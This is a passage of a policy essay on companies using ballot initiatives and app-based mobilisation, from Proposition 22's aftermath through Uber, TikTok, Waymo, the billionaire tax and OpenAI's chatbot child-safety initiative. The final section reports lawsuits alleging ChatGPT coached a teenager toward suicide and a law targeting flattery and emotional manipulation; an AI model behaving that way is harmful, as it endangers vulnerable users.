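The health stipend reached fewer drivers than the advertisements implied. In a poll by Tulchin Research, 86 percent of the drivers surveyed did not qualify for it, and many who did qualify knew little about how to claim it. The low rate is unsurprising, because a driver needs at least 15 engaged hours a week on one app to qualify and most drivers work far less. The stipend is worth most to someone who drives full time for a single company and buys their own insurance. The campaign had used occasional drivers to argue that drivers didn't need employment, but those drivers work too few hours to receive the stipend.

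Riders had heard that fares would rise if the measure failed, but fares also rose after it passed. According to the account Freedman cites, Instacart, Uber, Lyft and DoorDash had all raised prices or fees by February 2021. Part of the increase may have paid for the new benefits the measure gave contractors. The forecast of a much larger rise under AB 5 remains untested.

Proposition 22 entitles drivers to these payments but assigns no state agency to enforce them. After the *Castellanos* decision, the Department of Industrial Relations, where employees can file wage claims without a lawyer, said it had no authority over drivers' claims. A driver who thinks Uber has miscounted their engaged time has to dispute it with Uber, and Uber's standard contract sends most such disputes to private arbitration unless the driver has opted out. Few people will go to arbitration over a few hundred dollars.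 The companies also hold the records that would show whether they had underpaid drivers, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens.

### The union law of 2025

After the appeals court struck down the clause on union bills, the legislature needed only an ordinary majority to let drivers organise. Federal law guarantees the right to bargain collectively only to employees, so drivers needed a state law. Uber at first opposed AB 1340, the bill to grant them that right.

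On August 29, 2025, Governor Newsom announced a deal under which SEIU, Uber and Lyft would support AB 1340. Newsom would also back SB 371, which lowered the insurance that ride-hailing companies must carry against uninsured and underinsured motorists (Proskauer, *Fast Tracking Union Representation*, 2025). He signed AB 1340 on October 3, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (California Workplace Law Blog, *Assembly Bill 1340 California Gives Gig Drivers the Right to Organize*, 2025).

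The deal kept drivers classified as contractors, a status Uber and Lyft had together spent over $100 million to protect in 2020. It also lowered the companies' insurance costs. The unions gained a right that the companies' original text had made almost impossible to obtain.

The law requires each company to give the Public Employment Relations Board, the state agency in charge, a list of drivers who have completed at least 20 rides in the previous six months. A union that signs up 30 percent of active drivers can represent all of them without an election if no rival comes forward. The companies must then negotiate in good faith. Mondaq's *California And Illinois Expand Collective Bargaining Rights For Rideshare Drivers* (2026) lists pay, benefits and the process for removing drivers from the app among the subjects. The board must approve any agreement, probably because of antitrust law, which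 normally treats contractors who fix their prices together as a cartel. A state can exempt them if it actively supervises their agreements.

The California Gig Workers Union, which SEIU helped found, announced that it had passed the threshold on August 7, 2026, and the board certified it on September 9. CBS News' *California Uber, Lyft drivers win union recognition* (2026) reports that both companies promised to work with the union. Uber called the law "a historic compromise" that preserved drivers' independence.

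Reports differ on how many people the union represents. The Los Angeles Times' *California clears the way for Uber and Lyft driver union* (2026) gives SEIU's figure of about 350,000 ride-hailing drivers, while Truthout's *CA Rideshare Drivers Are Set for Union Certification* gives roughly 800,000. The number of signed cards fits the lower figure better, since the Los Angeles Times reports "tens of thousands" and 30 percent of 800,000 would be 240,000. Part of the gap may be people who drove too rarely to count as active. The unionization law covers only companies that carry passengers, so it excludes DoorDash and Instacart couriers, although Proposition 22 applies to them too.

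The union does not yet have a contract, but it hoped to begin bargaining by the end of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California Uber and Lyft drivers' union could be certified* (2026). Its demands include clearer information about pay, as well as health insurance and help with petrol prices, which Proposition 22's stipend and mileage payments were supposed to address. Buhl's *California rideshare drivers join counterparts in unionization push* (2026) reports that low pay and opaque pay rules had driven the organising from the start.

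Certification does not guarantee an agreement. Truthout points out that workers at Amazon and Starbucks have won union recognition and then waited years while the companies stalled. Capital & Main, which SEIU helps fund, produced the article. AB 1340 makes it an unfair practice to refuse to bargain in good faith or to withhold relevant information, and the board can rule on complaints. But the law's drafters forgot to say how anyone could appeal the board's rulings or enforce them in court. AB 2682, which got 69 votes in the Assembly, would fill that gap.

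Massachusetts is a few months ahead, with a drivers' union certified in May 2026 to represent about 70,000 drivers. An agreement there could be the first of its kind in the country. The union's acting head said the two sides had reached some tentative agreements but "haven't even gotten to economics yet", according to CBS News' *Massachusetts Uber and Lyft drivers demand better pay, protections*.

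## Attempts to repeat the victory, 2021 to 2026

Uber and Lyft were the first to try their California method again, though David McCuan had expected other businesses to regard it as "gold". They tried twice to put their own measure before Massachusetts voters. In 2024, after both attempts, those voters approved a union-sponsored ballot measure that led to the state's drivers' union.

### Massachusetts, 2021 to 2024

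In August 2021 Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and Instacart filed a proposal in Massachusetts that appeared nearly identical to Proposition 22, according to The Markup's *Can Uber and Lyft’s Copycat Ballot Measure Win in Massachusetts?* (2021). It offered drivers 120 percent of the minimum wage, or $18 an hour, plus 26 cents a mile, and again counted only engaged time. That month Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told investors he would rather the legislature pass a law. If the question went to voters, he said, "based on what happened in California, we're quite confident".

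Massachusetts was a harder test than California. Its version of the ABC test dated from 2004, and its attorney general, Maura Healey, had been suing Uber and Lyft since July 2020 for misclassifying drivers. Opponents had also studied Proposition 22, organised early, and recruited the New England branch of the NAACP, whose California counterpart had endorsed the companies' measure. Wes McEnany, who ran the opposing campaign, told Route Fifty (2022), a news site about state and local government, that he thought the Californian unions had been wrong to answer each driver who supported the measure with one who opposed it, because the companies could afford far more advertisements. He planned to talk instead about fares rising while drivers' pay fell.

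By the end of 2021 the companies had put nearly $18 million into the campaign, and their opponents had raised just over $1 million, according to CommonWealth Beacon, a Massachusetts news site. Lyft had messaged its drivers to warn that politicians wanted to restrict their independence. But the campaign never got as far as showing pop-ups to riders, because the state's highest court removed the measure from the ballot on June 14, 2022.

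Massachusetts allows an initiative to cover several subjects only if they are related or depend on each other, since voters, unlike legislators, cannot amend a bill before voting on it. Most of the companies' text dealt with drivers' status, pay and benefits. A vaguely worded section near the end also made drivers contractors in lawsuits by other people, such as a passenger whom a driver had assaulted or someone injured in a crash, which would have made it harder for those people to hold Uber or Lyft liable. Justice Scott Kafker (2022), in *Koussa v. Attorney Gen*, concluded for a unanimous court that these were two separate policy decisions, one of them "buried in obscure language". A voter might want the benefits for drivers and still want injured passengers to be able to sue the company. The attorney general's office had argued that the section would probably not affect such lawsuits,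 which if anything supports the court's complaint that voters could not tell what it meant.

The companies' coalition said a clear majority of voters would have passed the measure. Nobody can check this, but there is some reason to doubt it, because Joe Biden had won twice as many votes in the state as Donald Trump and Proposition 22 had done worst among Democrats. In Washington State, Uber and Lyft avoided such a contest by agreeing with local drivers in 2022 on a law that guaranteed minimum pay and workers' compensation but did not settle whether drivers were employees.

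For the 2024 ballot, the companies filed nine versions of their initiative to guard against another adverse ruling. According to Smith's *Last-minute $175m Uber, Lyft settlement throws wrench in ballot fight* (2024), these ranged from a bare statement that drivers are contractors to a detailed scheme of pay and benefits. The companies later narrowed them to five and told the court they would put only one to voters. The committee had raised $7.2 million by the end of 2023, according to Ballotpedia's *Massachusetts App-Based Drivers as Contractors and Labor Policies Initiative (2024)*.

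On June 27, 2024, the court ruled that the measure could go ahead. Hours later Healey's successor, Andrea Campbell, announced that Uber and Lyft had settled the state's lawsuit. In *AG Campbell Reaches Nation-Leading Settlement with Uber and Lyft* (2024), the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office said Uber would pay $148 million and Lyft $27 million, mostly to drivers they had underpaid. Drivers would receive at least $32.50 for each engaged hour, paid sick leave and accident insurance. Unlike under Proposition 22, they could also combine their hours on both apps to qualify for a health stipend. In return, the state stopped trying to make the companies treat drivers as employees. The agreement barred Uber and Lyft from funding the ballot measure, and without their money DoorDash and Instacart dropped it too.

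Both sides had reasons to settle. A trial over the drivers' status had begun in May, with closing arguments due the next day, and a defeat could have forced Uber and Lyft to employ their drivers. Campbell might have won in court in the summer and seen voters change the law in November. Her office said the settlement ended "the threat" of the initiative, so the measure evidently gave the companies some bargaining power. They still agreed to pay much more than they had offered in 2021. They accepted $32.50 an hour, while the earlier offer of $18 an hour plus 26 cents a mile comes to about $23 an hour at 20 miles an hour.

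The unions' measure stayed on the ballot and passed with 54 percent of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *Massachusetts Unionization and Collective Bargaining for Transportation Network Drivers Initiative (2024)*. It allowed drivers to bargain collectively without becoming employees, so we cannot infer from the result how the same voters would have decided whether drivers should be employees.

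### California's expensive failures of 2022

In November 2022 California voted on two rival measures to legalise sports betting. FanDuel, DraftKings and other gambling companies sponsored Proposition 27, which would have allowed betting online and on phones. Native American tribes that run casinos sponsored Proposition 26, which would have allowed betting only in person, at tribal casinos and racetracks. The committee for Proposition 27 raised $170.2 million and its opponents raised $238.1 million, according to Front Office Sports' *Sports Betting Trounced at California Polls*.

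Both measures lost. Two days after the election, Proposition 27 had about 17 percent of the vote, one of the worst results in a century of California initiatives, according to PBS SoCal's *What's Next for Sports Betting in California* (2022). Proposition 26 finished with 33 percent. Estimates of total spending vary, partly because of an error. Newser's *California Voters Say No to Sports Betting* (2022) notes that the Associated Press first reported nearly $600 million, then corrected the figure to nearly $460 million. The lower figure agrees with the filings cited in Vixio's *California Sports-Betting Ballot Measures Facing Heavy Defeats*, which show $169.4 million from seven betting companies and $285.8 million from two coalitions of tribes.

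The gambling companies had spent nearly as much as the sponsors of Proposition 22, but this time their opponents had more money. More than 50 tribes and tribal organisations opposed Proposition 27, and only three tribes supported it. In February, voters had been open to legal betting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Propositions 26 and 27, which would legalize sports gaming*. The pollster Mark DiCamillo blamed the sponsors for presenting two competing measures, which makes it harder for either to pass. Kimberly Nalder, a political scientist, thought many voters had decided to "throw up their hands" after months of attack advertising.

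The companies also had no legal sports bettors in California to mobilise. Their customers in other states could not vote, and Californians who voted No would lose nothing they already had. Proposition 27 therefore provides little evidence about in-app campaigning. But it shows that $170 million of advertising can fail badly when the other side can answer it and undecided voters have no reason to fear a No vote.

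On the same ballot, Lyft put millions of dollars into Proposition 30, which would have raised taxes on incomes above $2 million to pay for electric vehicles and wildfire prevention. State rules require ride-hailing companies to provide 90 percent of their rides in electric vehicles by 2030, and the subsidies would have helped Lyft comply. Governor Newsom and other opponents called the measure a "tax grab" by the company, and about 59 percent of voters rejected it (Hirneisen, *California voters reject tax hike on millionaires to fund EV incentives*). The state Democratic Party had supported it. The campaign for the measure blamed the defeat on thirty very rich people who, it said, had spent tens of millions of dollars on disinformation. But Newsom's attack must have been easy to make, since Lyft did stand to gain from the measure it was funding.

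### TikTok's call to Congress

The largest mobilisation of users after 2020 did not involve a ballot measure. On March 7, 2024, the video app TikTok showed American users a pop-up about a bill in the House of Representatives. The bill would force TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app within 165 days, or the app would lose access to American app stores. According to Semafor, the pop-up asked users to "stop a TikTok shutdown" by telling Congress to vote No. Fortune (2024) reported that TikTok also warned users that the government was about to take away the free expression of 170 million Americans.

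Some House offices received as many as 50 calls from TikTok users, and some switched off their phones. That afternoon the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 50 to 0. According to Axios' *Furious Congress plows forward with TikTok bill after user revolt* (2024), the unanimous vote reflected members' anger at the campaign. Mike Gallagher and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the Republican and the Democrat who led the House committee on China, accused TikTok of misrepresenting the bill as a ban and of trying to intimidate members. TikTok's warning resembled the empty map that Uber showed New Yorkers in 2015, but it was closer to the truth, because users would have lost the app if ByteDance refused to sell.

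The calls did not win over a single committee member. It is unclear whether they backfired or simply failed, since the bill had sponsors from both parties and might have passed the committee unanimously anyway. Techdirt's *When Viral Advocacy Fails* reports that some congressional staff dismissed the callers as pranksters or as "teenagers and old people". Most teenagers cannot vote, so legislators have less reason to fear them than Uber's adult riders. Many members also worried that a Chinese-owned company could influence American opinion, and a message that led thousands of Americans to call within hours was an example of that influence.

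In Culpepper and Thelen's terms, the bill's supporters had addressed people as citizens by making TikTok a national security issue, while TikTok addressed them as users. President Biden signed a version of the bill in April 2024, but TikTok remained available because President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement, starting in January 2025.

### Uber and the trial lawyers

Uber's next two initiatives concerned lawsuits after car crashes, as did the section that had caused the Massachusetts measure to fail. People who sue after a crash usually hire a lawyer on a contingency fee, meaning that the lawyer is paid only a share of any money the client wins. In Nevada, Uber proposed to cap this share at 20 percent in civil cases. The Nevada Supreme Court struck the initiative from the ballot in January 2025 because its description of the effects was "misleading and confusing", according to LAist's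 *Uber ballot initiative sparks showdown with lawyers, doctors*. Uber and the state's lawyers later reached a deal on an insurance bill.

That autumn Uber filed a more ambitious measure in California. It would have amended the state constitution to guarantee crash victims at least 75 percent of their settlement, limiting the lawyer to 25 percent instead of the usual third or more. It would also have limited how much victims could recover for medical costs. Both limits would have applied to all vehicle crashes, including those with no connection to Uber.

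Uber's campaign accused "billboard lawyers" of inflating medical bills and keeping up to half of what their clients won. In an earlier investigation, the Los Angeles Times had found a woman whose lawyer referred her for $500,000 of treatment, more than her $350,000 settlement. Opponents replied that few lawyers would take difficult cases for 25 percent, so the worst-injured victims would struggle to find one. The measure would let victims keep a larger share of each settlement but reduce the number of settlements, and the Legislative Analyst's Office also expected fewer lawsuits.

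Uber had a large financial interest in the outcome. Its reserves for insurance claims grew from $9.8 billion to $12.5 billion in 2025, and it tied part of its executives' bonuses that year to "insurance reform advocacy efforts", according to *Inside Uber’s $77 million plan to rewrite the California constitution* (Schultz, 2026). By May 2026 Uber was its committee's only donor and had given more than $77.5 million, slightly more than Uber and Postmates, which it now owns, together gave to the Proposition 22 campaign.

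This time Uber's opponents, trial lawyers and their allies, matched it by raising about $75 million from more than 1,000 contributors. They filed three initiatives of their own. One would have required Uber to check drivers' backgrounds every year, publish monthly figures on sexual misconduct and show passengers a safety-risk score for each driver. Uber then faced more than 3,300 federal claims from people who alleged that drivers had sexually assaulted them, so a campaign on this subject would have been very damaging. A second initiative would have cancelled Uber's measure if voters approved both.

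Both sides bought Super Bowl commercials, but there are no reports of Uber campaigning to riders in its app. Uber may have been saving in-app messages for the autumn. The issue also suited such messages less well than Proposition 22 had, because riders did not stand to lose service over lawyers' fees, and a pop-up about car crashes would be out of place just before a ride.

In a June 2026 deal, Uber agreed to strengthen passenger safety and the lawyers accepted limits on medical expenses in cases involving Uber or Lyft, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber, California Lawyers Strike Deal to Avoid Ballot Battles* (2026). On June 25 the California Secretary of State (2026) announced that the proponents had withdrawn Uber's initiative.

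Uber thus got part of what it wanted without having to win an election. Its chances of winning one were uncertain. Californians had rejected nearly identical measures in 1988 and 1996, and the new measure's official title began "Limits Automobile Accident Victims' Recovery". But Proposition 22 had passed despite an unfavourable title, and Nora Engstrom, a Stanford law professor who opposed the new measure, thought voters might well pass it because it looked so unthreatening.

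### Waymo's letters in Washington

Some critics thought Uber's Californian measure would also reduce its liability for driverless cars. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, already runs such cars in several cities. In early 2026 it asked supporters to write to officials in Washington, D.C., who had not yet approved its service. Briefly's *Waymo Asks the DC Public to Pressure Their City Officials* quotes the ready-made letter, in which the sender says they have seen Waymo's cars around the neighbourhood and look forward to better access and fewer accidents.

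The letters accompanied conventional lobbying. Waymo was paying $10,000 a month to a firm founded by a former council member and the same amount to another well-connected lobbyist, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Even so, by July the bill before the council would have allowed no rides before 2028 and capped each operator at 200 vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo expects D.C. robotaxi talks to continue this summer* (2026). Labour unions were trying to block the bill, and Waymo was still negotiating.

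Uber had used emails of this kind successfully in Virginia and New York, but only after it had started carrying passengers. Waymo followed the law and asked for permission first, so it lacked Uber's main political advantage, which was having riders who would complain if the city took their service away. It had only test vehicles in Washington, and if officials waited another year, they would disappoint people who wanted the service but would not disrupt anyone's commute.

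### The billionaire tax of November 2026

The most expensive campaign of these years was over Proposition 40, which did not involve an app. The measure would have imposed a one-time tax of 5 percent on the assets of California's billionaires, about 200 people. SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West, a healthcare workers' union, sponsored it to raise about $100 billion, mainly to replace federal healthcare funding that Congress had cut.

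Opponents formed a committee called Building a Better California, which raised more than $333 million, according to Fox LA's *California Prop. 40 fails*. Google co-founder Sergey Brin gave more than $130 million, and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and investor John Doerr each gave more than $40 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ballot measure spending tops $1 billion in California November election* (2026). The union spent over $32 million, about a tenth of what the committee raised.

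The committee also supported two countermeasures. The Los Angeles Times' *Billionaire tax ballot measure trails; California voters reject voter ID* (2026) points out that neither explicitly stated that it would cancel the billionaire tax. Proposition 41 would have required audits of programmes funded by new special taxes and tightened a limit on state spending. Proposition 42 banned new state taxes on personal property other than real estate, including savings and investments. Its supporters presented it as protection for ordinary people's retirement accounts.

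Voters rejected the billionaire tax, with 52.8 percent against it. Proposition 41 also failed, with nearly 55 percent against, but Proposition 42 passed with 52 percent, according to KTVU's *Prop. 40, California's 'billionaire tax' fails at the ballot box*. The union has promised to return in 2028, when any new wealth tax would also have to overcome the ban.

The donors achieved this with paid advertising, spending about $1 million a day in the last weeks. Several of them, including DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, had founded or led companies with enormous numbers of users. But they gave as individuals, and there are no reports of Google or DoorDash promoting the campaign to their users. This was probably sensible, because Google's users, unlike Uber's riders in 2020, stood to lose nothing directly if Brin paid the tax.

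The advertising seems to have moved opinion. Support for the tax fell as the campaign went on, and a poll in late October found 50 percent of likely voters against it. The advertisements also seem to have hurt Proposition 3, which made permanent an income tax on high earners that voters had approved in 2012 and extended in 2016. Almost nobody was campaigning against Proposition 3, but Tia Orr, the executive director of SEIU California, said its support kept falling as people saw advertisements against the billionaire tax, and that this caused "some panic at the end". Unions spent $80 million to support Proposition 3, and it passed. Orr was explaining why her side had spent so much, but the drop would be hard to account for without the advertisements.

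The donors opposing the tax had other advantages besides money. Newsom, the California Teachers Association, Planned Parenthood and the California Medical Association also opposed it, so Democrats received conflicting advice from organisations they trusted. *Tax the rich — sometimes* (Hwang, Yu and Kuang) quotes the political scientist Christian Grose as saying that Californians are sometimes more conservative on ballot measures than when they choose candidates. The donors also needed only a No vote to defeat the tax.

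Campaigns for and against all of California's measures that November attracted more than $1 billion, including nearly $179 million for proposals that their sponsors had withdrawn. Rick Hasen, a UCLA law professor who specialises in campaign finance, warned against drawing general conclusions from the spending, because this tax was aimed at the richest people in the state, who naturally spent heavily to stop it. Few measures give such a small group so much reason to fund a campaign, so the case doesn't indicate how often anyone will raise that much money. It does show what a budget of that size can do without an app.

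### What separates the wins from the losses

The table sets these cases beside the earlier votes.

| Case | Money, company or donor side v. opponents | Appeal to users | Could users lose a service? | Default to No helps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, Prop F, 2015 | $8.4m v. $0.8m | Yes, hosts and guests | Partly | Airbnb | Airbnb won |
| Austin, Prop 1, 2016 | $8.7m v. $0.13m | Yes, calls and texts | Yes | Opponents | Companies lost |
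| California, Prop 22, 2020 | $205.4m v. $18.9m | Yes, in the apps | Yes | Opponents | Companies won |
| Massachusetts, 2022 | $17.8m v. about $1m | Messages to drivers | Possibly | Opponents | Court removed it |
| California, Prop 27, 2022 | $170.2m v. $238.1m | None known | No | Opponents | Companies lost |
| California, Prop 30, 2022 | Millions from Lyft | None known | No | Opponents | Lyft's side lost |
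| TikTok, 2024 | No ballot campaign | Yes, in the app | Yes | No public vote | Bill became law |
| Massachusetts, 2024 | $7.2m v. none reported, to end of 2023 | None known | Possibly | Opponents | Companies dropped it in a settlement |
| Nevada, lawyers' fees, 2025 | No vote held | None known | No | Opponents | Court removed it |
| Waymo in Washington, 2026 | Lobbying only | Yes, letters | No, not yet running | No public vote | No approval by July |
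| California, lawyers' fees, 2026 | $77.5m v. about $75m | None known | No | Opponents | Uber withdrew it after a deal |
| California, Prop 40, 2026 | Over $333m for all three measures v. $32m | None known | No | Donors | Donors won |
| California, Prop 41, 2026 | Same committee | None known | No | Opponents | Donors lost |
| California, Prop 42, 2026 | Same committee | None known | No | Opponents | Donors won |

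Nobody seems to have repeated Uber and Lyft's whole method since 2020. TikTok and Waymo appealed to their users, but to put pressure on officials rather than to win a popular vote. The betting companies and the billionaires did try to win over voters, but only through advertising. These cases are therefore better evidence about the conditions around a campaign than about how many votes an in-app pop-up wins.

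Voters' default to No explains much of this pattern. Airbnb and the billionaires needed voters to reject a proposal, and both succeeded. Only Propositions 22 and 42 won a Yes vote, and the sponsors of both offered to preserve something people already had, their rides or their savings. Proposition 41 had the same donors and was on the same ballot as Proposition 42, but it offered audits and spending rules, and it lost. Two victories are too few to establish a rule, but they fit DiCamillo's view that voters' caution helped the Yes side in 2020.

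A credible warning that service would end was not enough on its own for a company to win. Uber and Lyft did leave Austin, and TikTok's users did risk losing the app. In 2020 a court order supported the companies' warning, whereas in Austin voters could blame the companies for choosing to leave.

Companies had less success against well-funded opponents. Proposition 27 lost to a better-funded opposition, and Uber settled with lawyers who had matched its budget. When opponents had little money, the company or donor side usually did well. Austin is a large exception, and in Massachusetts in 2022, unions stopped a much richer campaign by going to court.

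Since 2020, Uber has gained more by threatening ballot measures than by passing them. The threat worked in Massachusetts in 2024 and in California in 2026. In both cases, the other side had something to offer in exchange and a reason to avoid a vote. The same tactic had failed against AB 5 in 2019. Uber has backed at least four measures in three states since Proposition 22, and none of them has gone to a vote.

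## AI companies and ballot measures, 2025 and 2026

OpenAI proposed a California ballot initiative in December 2025 to regulate its own product, ChatGPT. A children's advocacy group had filed a stricter proposal six weeks earlier. Neither proposal reached the ballot, but no AI developer seems to have come closer to what Uber and Lyft did in 2020 with Proposition 22, when they wrote a law about themselves and asked voters to pass it.

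### Two child-safety initiatives become one

The dispute began in the legislature. In October 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan on companion chatbots, which can sustain something like a personal relationship with a user. It would have required companies to meet basic safety requirements before offering these chatbots to minors. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates films and apps for parents, sponsored the bill. Its *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blames the veto on a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign. OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Newsom did sign a milder bill, SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla. It requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind people every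 three hours that they are talking to an AI.

On October 22, Common Sense Media's chief executive, Jim Steyer, filed a ballot initiative that would have kept minors off certain chatbots, banned smartphones during the school day and set damages for harm that chatbots or social media caused to children (Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence* (2025)). OpenAI filed its own initiative on December 5. CalMatters reports that it largely repeated an existing law, SB 243, and that critics thought OpenAI wanted to block stronger protections. Padilla called OpenAI's initiative a "deceptive initiative", according to ArcaMax.

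Each initiative contained a clause that would void the other if the other received fewer votes, so OpenAI's milder measure could have defeated the stricter one by winning more votes.

Child safety was also a politically convenient subject. President Trump signed an executive order that December to challenge burdensome state AI laws in court, but Klaus and colleagues note that the order suggested leaving child-safety laws to the states. Public opinion on chatbots was less settled than the campaigns implied. In Klaus and colleagues' summer 2025 poll, 46 percent of Californians said they were concerned about family members using AI for companionship, and 43 percent said they were not.

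On January 9, 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced that they had merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. The News International's *OpenAI, Common Sense Media back AI safety ballot* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI would put at least $10 million into the campaign. Most of that amount could have gone to the petition alone, which would have cost about $8.2 million at Ballotpedia's 2024 average of $15.08 per required signature. The Proposition 22 campaign raised twenty times the $10 million OpenAI pledged.

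Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told KQED that Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that AI companies needed the public's trust to keep their "societal license" to operate. Steyer said that competing measures would have confused voters. Common Sense Media (2026) presented itself as the author of the combined text, but the text was legally an amendment to OpenAI's initiative, and OpenAI's lawyer, Thomas Hiltachk, remained the proponent.

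### What the merged measure kept and dropped

Common Sense Media gave up its school smartphone ban and its ban on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk. It also gave up families' right to sue under the new rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026).

The measure still went well beyond SB 243. Companies would have had to estimate users' ages, assess the risks to children every year, pay for independent audits and offer parents controls such as time limits. They could not have targeted advertising at children, or sold children's data without a parent's consent. The California Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-036* (2026) estimated that the measure would cost the state between a few million and tens of millions of dollars a year. The attorney general could have sought up to $1,000 for each failure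 to put a safeguard in place, and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation.

Two advocacy groups, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California, objected to an OpenAI-backed ballot measure in a letter to lawmakers. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* quotes their complaint that the measure was limited to "severe harms" and would shield companies from liability for damage to children's mental health.

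The filed text, Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), partly supports them. It defines severe harm as significant physical injury from suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. Companies would have had to assess and reduce only risks of that kind, so the definition would not have covered a child who became deeply depressed but was not physically hurt. But separate clauses required reasonable measures against chatbots that encouraged eating disorders, isolation from friends and family, or emotional dependence.

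The critics were also right that the measure limited lawsuits. Only the attorney general could have enforced the new duties. The measure protected the right of a child or parent to sue individually for actual harm under other state laws, but did not extend this protection to class actions. The full audit reports would have been confidential, so families could not have relied on them when preparing a case.

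### The dispute over later changes

CITED's John Bennett worried most about how hard the measure would be to amend after it passed. The legislature could have amended it only by a two-thirds vote of each house, and only in ways that furthered its purposes. Bennett thought this would stop lawmakers from responding to new dangers within a year or two, and he suspected it was the reason OpenAI had wanted a ballot measure.

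The two-thirds rule came from OpenAI's side of the merger. Steyer's original initiative would have let the legislature amend it by a simple majority, as it can with any ordinary law. Padilla had a similar objection but thought the measure would amend the state constitution, as CalMatters and KQED reported in January. The filed text was an ordinary statute, as Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative* states.

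OpenAI's rule requires a two-thirds vote, or 54 votes in the Assembly. That is a real obstacle, but a much lower one than the seven-eighths vote, or 70 votes, that Proposition 22 requires. The technical bill on drivers' unions that got 69 Assembly votes in 2026 would have passed easily under OpenAI's rule and failed by one vote under Proposition 22's. A bill that the industry opposed would have had more trouble, since a company can often find enough allies to block a two-thirds vote even when it could not win a majority.

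Common Sense Media did not directly answer the letter. It told KQED that the measure would be the strongest youth AI safety law in the country, whether voters or the legislature passed it. Steyer had said from the start that he would use whatever route produced a law. Bennett found the strategy puzzling because advocates usually file a very strong measure and then negotiate it down with the legislature. Steyer had instead compromised with OpenAI first and left his usual allies out of the talks.

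### Shelved in February, law in September

The initiative's backers put it on hold in February after talks with groups that opposed it, according to Wikipedia's article on the campaign committee, *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*. OpenAI was still the committee's only funder in April. The backers do not seem to have withdrawn the measure at the time, since an April copy of Ballotpedia's *California AI Companion Chatbot Regulations Initiative (2026)* still listed it as cleared for signature gathering.

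In mid-March a coalition of child-safety and technology groups wrote to OpenAI asking it to withdraw the initiative completely. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation that signed the letter, quotes its statement that "a company with this record does not get to write the rules." By then at least seven families were suing OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations that they linked to ChatGPT. The company had also disclosed that more than a million people a week discussed suicidal thoughts with the chatbot, a figure that doesn't measure how many of them it harmed or helped. The lawsuits would have given opponents a powerful campaign theme, much as the sexual-assault claims against Uber would have.

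The legislature then passed SB 1119, which Newsom signed on September 10, 2026. It is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents allege that ChatGPT coached him. The law limits how long minors may talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents to threats of self-harm (Lecher 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Like the shelved initiative, it requires independent audits and annual risk assessments, according to Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*.

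The law goes further than the initiative on the points that critics had raised. Companies are liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output, including romantic role-play, excessive flattery and emotional manipulation as well as self-harm. OpenAI supported it anyway. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) describes sometimes heated negotiations between OpenAI and the people who wrote the law. Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon also took part. Anthropic obtained an exemption because it does not allow users under 18.

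This was a sharp change for OpenAI. In 2025 Lehane had supported the goal behind a federal moratorium on state AI laws, arguing that a patchwork of rules would confuse and burden companies. By the summer of 2026 he was talking about "reverse federalism", in which a few state laws would become the model for a national one.

It is hard to tell how much the ballot measure contributed to Adam's Law. OpenAI's willingness in January to finance strict-sounding rules must have made it harder to oppose similar rules in a bill. But Bauer-Kahan and Padilla had been working on chatbots before anyone filed an initiative, the lawsuits were multiplying, and no account describes a trade like those Uber made in Massachusetts and California. The developers ended up with a law that the legislature can tighten by a simple majority.

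### Citizens' measures against the developers

Three other AI initiatives, all more threatening to OpenAI, were filed in California at about the same time. Alexander Oldham, an East Bay resident with no political campaign experience, submitted two of them on December 1, 2025. One would have created a commission to license AI companies, audit them and deny them permission to expand their systems' capabilities. CalMatters reports that the commission could have slowed or stopped a model's development if its members suspected a catastrophic risk to Californians. Of everything filed that year, this proposal came closest to addressing whether anyone may build superintelligence. Oldham's other initiative would have required AI companies that claim to serve the public to file plans for doing so and get them approved by a second commission.

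Oldham withdrew both proposals within three months. The state notified county clerks on February 26, 2026, in Hackeling's *Withdrawal of 2011, Related to Artificial Intelligence Worker Protection* (2026) and *Withdrawal of 2010, Related to Artificial Intelligence*. SFist's *East Bay man scraps ballot measures due to pressure from OpenAI* (2026) reports that Oldham told Politico he gave up because of intimidation by OpenAI. It had emerged that he was the stepbrother of a senior employee at Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor. Oldham said he had written the proposals himself, with legal help from chatbots, and that he had been naive to try.

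OpenAI had an obvious reason to ask whether a rival was behind the measures. But a relative's job does not show that Anthropic was involved, and the proposals would have bound Anthropic too. The account of intimidation comes from Oldham himself. Whatever happened between him and OpenAI, he was very unlikely to get the measures on the ballot, because he needed about $8 million to gather signatures and had no known backer.

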